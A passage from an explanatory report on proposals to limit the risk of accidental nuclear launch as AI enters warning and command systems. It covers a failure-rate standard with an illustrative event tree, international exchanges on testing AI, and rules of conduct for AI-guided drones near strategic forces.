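Saltini and Pan base their alternative on the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once mostly prescribed safety features. In 1986 they also set a measurable goal of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states might keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year, using whatever mix of people and machines they choose.

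Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows an initial fault through each safeguard that could stop it. One branch might look like this, with invented figures.

| Event | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Software reports an attack that isn't happening | 1 in 10 per year |
| Other sensors fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Officers fail to catch it | 1 in 100 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 |

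Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million per year, exactly the limit. If years of good results make the officers so trusting that they miss one false alarm in five, the risk rises to 1 in 500,000, twenty times the limit, even with a human in the loop. The safeguards may also fail together. If one false alarm in a thousand has a cause that fools both the sensors and the officers, that alone adds a risk of 1 in a million.

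Unlike any existing pledge, this method treats the officer as a part of the system that can fail and requires an estimate of the officer's failure rate. By the rule of three, confirming the limit directly would take 30 million years without an accidental launch, so the method relies on estimates for each branch. These are hard to make because, while reactor engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times, nobody can observe how often a president believes a false warning.

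Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify. They think trying would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough. A failure-rate standard seems most useful inside a government, for comparing two designs and finding the weakest safeguard. It would be a poor basis for a treaty, since each state could choose convenient figures and its rivals couldn't check them.

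### Exchanges on testing and rules of conduct

Nuclear states could also discuss how they test AI without sharing the systems or the test results. For instance, they could compare methods for planting false alarms in exercises to see whether officers catch them. Su and colleagues suggest common frameworks for assessing AI risks, at least among states that already cooperate. They cite earlier cooperation on the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want reviews of nuclear safeguards, like one the United States announced in 2022, to cover failures of AI models. Kimball proposes that governments report regularly to a standing international group of experts.

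Such exchanges could help a less experienced state avoid a mistake that others have already found, which is in everyone's interest, though they would not expose a state determined to cheat. Saltini and Pan would begin with the United States and China because they already have a joint statement to build on.

Su and colleagues also propose rules for how forces behave near each other, modelled on the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on preventing incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Similar rules could keep AI-guided drones away from another state's missile submarines and warning radars. None of the pledges addresses the danger such drones pose, although Ukrainian drones with AI guidance already damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025.

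Ukraine would have had little reason to accept such a rule, because Russia used those bombers to fire conventional missiles at it. Such an agreement is more realistic between rivals at peace, who can see most violations themselves and gain little from a collision.

Kimball's most ambitious proposal is for nuclear states to abandon plans that call for prompt retaliation, so that leaders would have less need for software that saves them a few minutes. But Su and colleagues find that states with such plans seem to be growing more committed to them. The United States claims that China may be adopting a similar policy, and India has reportedly been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia.
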